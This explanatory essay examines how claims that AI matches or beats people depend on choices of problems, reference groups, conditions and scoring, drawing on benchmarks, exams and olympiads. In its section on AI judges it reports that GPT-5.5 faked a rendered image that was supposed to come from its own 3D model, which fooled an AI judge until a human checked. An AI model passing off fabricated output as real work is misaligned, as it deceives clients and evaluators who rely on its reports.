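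Across varied work, the time a task takes people seems to be a poor guide to its difficulty for AI. On GDPval, models did best on tasks that take people under two hours, and their win rates fell as tasks got longer. But on the Remote Labor Index, success didn't fall as human working time rose. The Center for AI Safety notes that a skilled person can sometimes transcribe music quickly, which the models still can't do, while the models finish in minutes some coding and digital art projects that would take a person hours.

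The evaluators' judgments are also less certain than they look. Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but high agreement is easy to reach when almost every project fails. Two evaluators who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time. The reported rate is therefore weak evidence of how well evaluators would agree on borderline work, which becomes more common as agents improve.

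Replacing the human evaluators with an AI judge made the results less reliable. The Center for AI Safety adjusted an AI judge to match human verdicts on older AI models, then tried it on newer ones. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times the share that human evaluators passed. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom that was supposed to come from its 3D model. An evaluator had to open the 3D model to notice.

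### Paying for the failures

The Remote Labor Index result also depends on what is counted. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects, but they were mostly cheaper ones and made up only 1.2% of the total value ($1,720 of $143,991).

Mazeika and colleagues also calculate how much the whole set of projects would cost if clients used AI wherever it succeeded for less money. With $h_i$ as the freelancer's price for project $i$ and $a_i$ as the cheapest successful AI attempt, the saving is

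$$1-\frac{\sum_i \min(h_i,a_i)}{\sum_i h_i}$$

If every AI attempt fails, $a_i$ is infinite and the client pays the freelancer's price. The formula therefore leaves out the money spent on failed attempts, as if the client knew in advance which projects AI could do.

A client who can't tell which projects suit the agent has to pay for an attempt to find out. The projects cost about $600 each on average, so an agent that succeeds 15.8% of the time saves about $95 in freelancer fees per attempt, if the projects it completes are of average value. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 per attempt. If it always spent that much, trying it first on every project would cost more than going straight to a freelancer, even without counting the cost of checking its work. Most attempts stayed below the limit, so the client could end up with a small saving or a small loss. A client who knew which projects to give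 the agent would do much better.

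## Which comparison protocols hold up

In every comparison so far, the result depended on someone's choice of problems, people, conditions or scoring rule. The table lists ten claims and what is left of each after a recalculation:

| Claim | Choice behind it | Who chose | Side it favored | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry is close to gold | Problems its language could express | Developers | AI | About bronze level on all 50 problems |
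| Two AI systems reached IMO gold in 2025 | Own hardware, private attempts | Developers | AI | The scores, for that contest |
| o1-ioi passed the IOI gold threshold | 10,000 submissions per problem | Developers | AI | An average contestant's result |
| Agent K is at Kaggle Grandmaster level | Contests that awarded no medals | Developers | AI | A rating near the median Master's |
| GPT-4 is at the 90th percentile on the bar exam | February test-takers | Researchers | AI | The pass, and about the 62nd percentile of first-timers |
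| ChatGPT is near the pass mark on three medical exams | No images, no indeterminate answers | Researchers | AI | The claim for two of the three |
| GPT-4 beats 99.98% of readers | Simulated readers | Researchers | AI | A 21-point lead over the average reader |
| MAI-DxO is four times as accurate as physicians | Hard cases, generalists without references | Journal editors and researchers | AI | The lead over generalists working alone |
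| o3 beats 94% of virology experts | Questions in each expert's own field | Test designers | People | The 94%, as a share of paired contests |
| GPT-5.2 is at or above expert level | Well-specified tasks, ties counted as successes | Developers | AI | A smaller lead, on those tasks |

The choice helped the AI system in nine of the ten cases. Several of these cases are well known only because someone disputed them, so the count doesn't imply that nine in ten AI claims are inflated. Many of the choices also had an ordinary reason, such as the program being unable to read pictures.

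### What recalculation can repair

Each kind of selection needs a different correction. If developers left out problems, anyone with the full list can count the missing ones as failures and compare the total with people's scores on the same list. If they picked an unusual reference group, the AI can be compared with another group, provided that group's scores exist. Such scores existed for the bar exam, but not for the online readers, whom nobody had tested individually. Correcting for a scoring rule takes only a recount, such as one that splits ties equally.

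Working conditions are harder to correct for, because the only way to find out how a physician would have scored with a textbook is to run the test again. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much working conditions can affect scores on questions about images. The study tested 153 people using 960 questions from ten existing benchmarks. Each person saw some images for 80 milliseconds and others for as long as they liked. The question came before the image in half of the trials and after it in the other half.

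People got 67% right when they had only a glimpse and hadn't seen the question beforehand, and 81% when they saw the question first and had unlimited time. Of 20 AI models that answered the same questions, 13 beat the first score but only six beat the second.

An 80-millisecond glimpse is too short for a sensible human baseline, so ordinary differences in test conditions probably affect scores less than that time limit did. With unlimited time, people scored about five points higher when they saw the question first. The answer format had a larger effect. On questions that originally had up to five options, people scored 16 to 21 points lower with all the options than with only two.

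Kang and colleagues also couldn't reproduce some published human scores. On V\*, a benchmark about small details in large images, the published human score is 99%. Their participants averaged at most 61%, even though they chose between only two answers. The images were no more than 6.7 inches wide on the screen, so some details may have been too small to see. Showing everyone the same image on a fixed screen can therefore be unfair to people. Kang and colleagues recommend letting participants zoom in or labeling the human score as limited by the display.

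### What benchmark papers leave out

Outsiders can correct a flawed comparison only if it is properly documented. *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist for designing, running and reporting human baselines, based on measurement theory and earlier work on AI evaluation. Wei and colleagues applied the checklist to 115 published baselines and concluded that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure differences between people and AI reliably, although developers often use them to claim "super-human" performance. Romero and colleagues rely on this review when they criticize existing human baselines.

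Kang and colleagues give exact figures for one field. They checked 101 papers that introduced benchmarks of questions about images:

- 52 had no human score.
- 28 gave a human score without the number of people tested.
- One stated a time limit, and one gave the screen resolution.

Only about a fifth of the papers gave both a human score and the number of people it was based on. Readers can't tell from the other papers whether the tests were done carefully.

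The checklist items most useful for selection show who the people were and how their test differed from the AI system's. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, developers should report the participants' qualifications and how they recruited them. A developer with no human baseline has to explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three companies' reports from spring 2025 with this standard. All three included several of the recommended details, but many appeared inconsistently and a few appeared in none.

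Disclosing a choice on a checklist doesn't make the choice fair. Microsoft's researchers disclosed the limits on the physicians in their study, but the headline figures are still easy to misread.

### Questions that are harder for one side

Differential item functioning means that a question is easier for members of one group than for members of another with the same overall ability. Test makers look for it to catch unfair questions. For example, a student who is good at math but still learning English can get a math problem wrong because its wording is difficult.

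Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, applied the idea to people and language models. For each question, they compared students and chatbots who had done equally well on the rest of the test. Their main method fits this equation:

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P}=\beta_0+\beta_1R+\beta_2G+\beta_3RG$$

Here $P$ is the chance of a right answer, $R$ is the number of other questions answered correctly, and $G$ is 0 for students and 1 for chatbots. If $\beta_2$ and $\beta_3$ are both zero, students and chatbots with the same $R$ have the same chance of answering the question correctly. A nonzero $\beta_2$ means one group has an advantage, and a nonzero $\beta_3$ means the advantage changes with ability.

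Six chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic took each of two tests 20 times. One was a 22-question chemistry test that 931 high school students had taken, and the other was the 40 math questions of a university entrance exam. The method flagged ten questions on each test.

To check for false alarms, Zeinfeld and colleagues replaced the chatbots with random groups of students 50 times. The method flagged nothing on the entrance exam, but on the chemistry test it repeatedly flagged three questions, one of them among the original ten. All three barely distinguished strong students from weak ones, and the researchers recommend excluding such questions.

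The published success rates for each chemistry question show how much a choice of questions could change the comparison:

| Chemistry questions | Chatbots | Students |
|---|---|---|
| All 22 | 76% | 71% |
| Four flagged as favoring chatbots | 89% | 46% |
| Four flagged as favoring students | 49% | 87% |

The chatbots lead students by 5 points on the whole test and by 43 on one set of four questions, but trail by 38 on another. These two sets are extreme because their questions were picked for the difference between chatbot and student scores. But a filter chosen without regard to scores can also change the gap. Two of the questions that favor students are about diagrams of particles in a solution, and dropping just those two would raise the chatbots' lead from 5 points to 9.

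Chemistry experts who reviewed the flagged questions found that the chatbots avoided common misconceptions, such as the idea that table salt consists of atoms rather than ions. The chatbots did worse on diagrams and on long calculations that depended on a subtle phrase.

The study has some weaknesses. Twenty runs of one chatbot are much more alike than twenty students, and the chatbots were a mix of older and newer models. The newer ones may also have seen the questions in training. A second, simpler method flagged 17 of the 22 chemistry questions, but its labels look reversed, since students scored higher on every question listed as favoring chatbots. Zeinfeld and colleagues attribute some of these reversals to the adjustment for ability, but that seems unlikely to explain all 17, because the two groups had similar overall scores. The main method's labels match the raw scores.

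### From a subset to the whole test

A short test can stand in for a long one if the questions that are hard for one test-taker are also hard for the others. An AI system can break this rule. Suppose its chance of answering question $j$ correctly is given by

$$\log\frac{P_j}{1-P_j}=\theta-b_j+d_j$$

where $\theta$ is the system's ability, $b_j$ is the question's difficulty for people, and $d_j$ is the system's own advantage or handicap on that question. The score on a subset depends on the values of $d_j$ in that subset and contains no information about the values elsewhere.

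For example, suppose a person of the same ability as the system would have a 50% chance on every question. If $d_j$ is 1 on the questions the system can read and −3 on the others, the system gets 73% of the readable questions right and 5% of the others. Someone who sees only the readable questions can't distinguish this system from one that would score 73% on everything. AlphaGeometry was an extreme case, since no amount of ability helps with a problem the program can't accept. Reweighting by difficulty doesn't solve this if the weights describe difficulty for people.

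Other studies also find that people and models struggle with different things. *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap* (2026) ranks 18 Vietnamese school exams by students' average marks and by the marks of several models. The correlations between the student and model rankings were 0.02, 0.04 and 0.35 for three open models, and ranged from −0.14 to 0.22 for five closed models. Students did worst on the 2025 mathematics exam, averaging 4.78 out of 10, but one of the open models got full marks on it. With only 18 exams, a correlation of 0.04 has a 95% interval from about −0.4 to 0.5, so a moderate relationship is still possible.

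*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) compares how difficult individual questions are for language models with several measures of how difficult they are for people. Most datasets showed little or no positive correlation between the two.

Romero and colleagues are more optimistic, arguing that people's and AI systems' errors do correlate when researchers have a good measure of difficulty. They cite results on addition, anagrams and how long tasks take people. Both sides may be right. Adding longer numbers is harder for nearly everyone, so difficulty within one narrow kind of task can be similar for people and machines. But difficulty is much less likely to match across chemistry diagrams, long calculations and common misconceptions, and most exams mix several kinds of questions.

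*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) makes a stronger objection. A test score represents an underlying trait, such as mathematical ability, only if the questions measure the same thing in every group. Researchers have to check this before they interpret a model's score as they would a person's. The objection is a good reason to doubt statements like "the model reasons like a gold medalist", but it doesn't affect the narrower claim that a system scored higher than certain people on certain questions.

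### Scales based on the world's population

Romero and colleagues want to replace comparisons with whoever took a particular test by placing every question on a scale based on all of humanity. If a share $p$ of the world's population could answer a question correctly, its level is

$$L=-\log_B(p)$$

With a base $B$ of 10, a question that 1% of people could answer is at level 2, and one that 0.1% could answer is at level 3. A system's level would then mean the same thing on every test.

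The base differed between abilities. Going up one level cut the estimated success rate about 32-fold on the task-length scale but only fivefold on the knowledge scale.

$p$ is hard to find because nobody has tested the whole world. One question from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, asks for a man's walking speed, and 19% of the students answered it correctly. The question would be at level 0.7 if everyone else in the world did equally well. Romero and colleagues give a language model the question, the success rate and a description of the students, and ask it to estimate the rate for the whole world. The model has to allow for differences in age, schooling, health and forgetting.

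To test the method, they gave models the success rate of one subgroup, such as people from one country, and asked for the rate among all test-takers, which was already known. The last column shows what happens if the subgroup's own rate serves as the estimate, with no language model involved:

| Test | Models' correlation with true rates | Models' average error | Subgroup's rate, unadjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
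| ICAR, a set of reasoning puzzles | 0.92 to 0.98 | 3 to 4 points | 0.95, 7 points |
| PISA | 0.76 to 0.83 | 9 to 11 points | |
| TIMSS, school math and science | 0.53 to 0.71 | 12 to 16 points | 0.83, 13 points |

The models roughly halved the error on the reasoning puzzles, but on TIMSS their estimates tracked the true rates less closely than the unadjusted figures did. They did best for countries such as the United States, England and Australia, with a correlation of 0.59. For another group that included Singapore, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia, the correlation was 0.02. Romero and colleagues describe this difference as a useful sensitivity to cultural distance and expect better models to narrow it. But most people live outside the English-speaking countries, so a scale for the whole world needs accurate estimates for the countries where these models did worst.

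Other research suggests caution about asking language models how hard a question is for people. *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (2026) reports that, for the languages section of Brazil's national exam, the best model's difficulty ranking had a correlation of 0.30 with the real one. Models can also rank questions fairly well and still get the actual difficulty wrong. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) cites a case with a typical error of 1.9 on a scale that ran only from −2 to 2. These tests are harder than Romero and colleagues' because the models didn't start from a known success rate.

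Better models may not be better at estimating how hard questions are for people. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) tested several models on this task, using questions from a reading and writing exam. GPT-4.1 did best, while the newer GPT-5.4 tended to underestimate the difficulty. A model that can easily answer nearly every question may be poor at estimating which ones people find hard.

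Even with perfect estimates, these scales would be better suited to everyday abilities than to medal claims. At base 10, level 5 means one person in 100,000. If PISA's roughly 450,000 students were typical of the world, only four or five of them would be at that level. The world's population also includes babies and people with dementia, and Romero and colleagues acknowledge that this makes "human level" easier to reach.

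### What better protocols would cost

Publishing the full-set score beside the subset score would have corrected the AlphaGeometry claim. Chervonyi and colleagues did this a year later, in a table that gives both scores for the program and for each group of medalists. Reporting both scores takes almost no extra work for the AI system, but the human scores can be harder to get. The IMO publishes marks for every problem, but many exam boards publish only totals or pass rates.

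Using several reference groups would have corrected the bar exam percentile. Alarifi and Alam did this for the informatics olympiad by giving both the average contestant's score and the average gold medalist's. That took little extra work because official results existed for every contestant. For the bar exam, Martínez had to model the scores of first-time test-takers. More groups also give a press office more percentiles to choose from, so the main percentile should be the one for the group that the claim is about.

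Giving both sides identical questions and tools is the most expensive protocol. It would have made the MAI-DxO comparison fairer to physicians, although a search engine would have closed only part of the gap. Kang and colleagues needed 35,136 answers for 960 questions, and that gave each question only about six online answers per viewing condition. Their questions take seconds to answer, but a GDPval task takes a professional almost seven hours. Having six professionals do each of its 220 main tasks would take about 8,900 hours. A smaller random sample of tasks, with several human answers for each, would often be a better use of the money than a large set with one human answer for each.

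A fixed limit on time and attempts would have ruled out the claim that o1-ioi reached the gold threshold, because that result took 10,000 submissions. OpenAI also published the model's score under the normal limit. Reporting both scores is even better than only fixing a limit, because readers can see how much the extra submissions added. A limit is easy to set but can be hard to define, since 4.5 hours is not much of a restriction on a system that can run hundreds of copies at once.

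People also disagree about which limits matter. Marcus (2025) wrote in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?* that Gemini Deep Think took the 2025 olympiad under the same conditions as the contestants. The mathematician Emily Riehl objected in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* that models often write several solutions and submit the best. Both descriptions are partly right, because the time limit was the same but the number of attempts was not. Tao writes that measured ability can vary by several orders of magnitude with resources, assistance and how results are reported. Developers should therefore state the computing power and number of private attempts as well as the hours.

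Fresh problems with independent grading would have removed much of the doubt about GPT-4's bar exam essays, which two of the study's authors graded knowing that an AI model had written them. Fresh problems also reduce the risk of contamination. But new contests are rare and their content changes. In *IMO 2025*, sragavan99 (2025), a grader at that olympiad, argues that such changes make it essentially impossible to compare one year's AI models exactly with the next year's. The uneven problems of 2025 are an example.

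Independent grading of the answers does not establish how the system produced them, and at the 2025 olympiad this remained unclear. sragavan99 calls claims of "official" grading there "misrepresentations at best", since asking a few coordinators to check solutions isn't the same as grading through the olympiad's official channels. sragavan99 thinks an outside body should set and publish the test conditions. The 2026 process came closer to this, with a deadline and grading by the organizers. Burnell and colleagues also propose that an independent third party audit both the tasks and the results, which costs money and requires developers to give outsiders access.

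Announcing the selection rules in advance would have helped most with Agent K. If Huawei's researchers had listed the competitions and defined "gold" before the first run, readers could have objected that some of those competitions awarded no medals. Registering every entry before a contest would also stop companies from quietly withdrawing after a bad result. The drawback is mostly lost flexibility, for instance when someone later finds that an answer key is wrong. The rules can allow for this by defining in advance what counts as a faulty question.

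Announcing a biased rule for selecting problems doesn't make it fair. AlphaGeometry's developers stated their rule clearly, but it still excluded the problems that the program couldn't handle. With old problems, it is also hard to verify that developers announced the rule before they knew which ones their system could solve.

### Are equal conditions artificial?

One objection to testing AI under human conditions is that nobody uses it that way. A company that can run a thousand attempts at once has no reason to limit itself to one, and a hospital wouldn't slow a program down to a doctor's speed. An evaluation that removes these advantages may underestimate what the system can do.

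That is true if the question is what a system can do in use, but whether it matches a person is a different question. Burnell and colleagues treat the two as complementary. They would compare cognitive abilities under equal conditions, and separately test a system on the real work before anyone relies on it. They prefer to test a complete system, with its built-in tools, rather than the model alone. They acknowledge the awkward result that a model then seems more intelligent when it has better software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

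A test of practical use has to give people their normal advantages too. Doctors at work can look things up and ask colleagues. Microsoft's comparison didn't allow this, so it didn't measure how MAI-DxO would do against doctors in practice. The conditions were also unequal, since the system could combine several simulated doctors while each physician worked alone. A hospital deciding whether to buy such a system would learn more from a trial of doctors working with and without it, as was done in Kenya.

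Reporting an AI system's result as a medal or percentile implies that it matched people at that level under the contest's or exam's rules on time, help and attempts. A developer who wants to show what a system can do without those limits can describe the result directly. For an olympiad entry, that would mean reporting the number of problems solved, the time taken and the computing power used. These figures are useful to someone who wants to solve hard math problems, and they don't depend on the cutoff for a gold medal.
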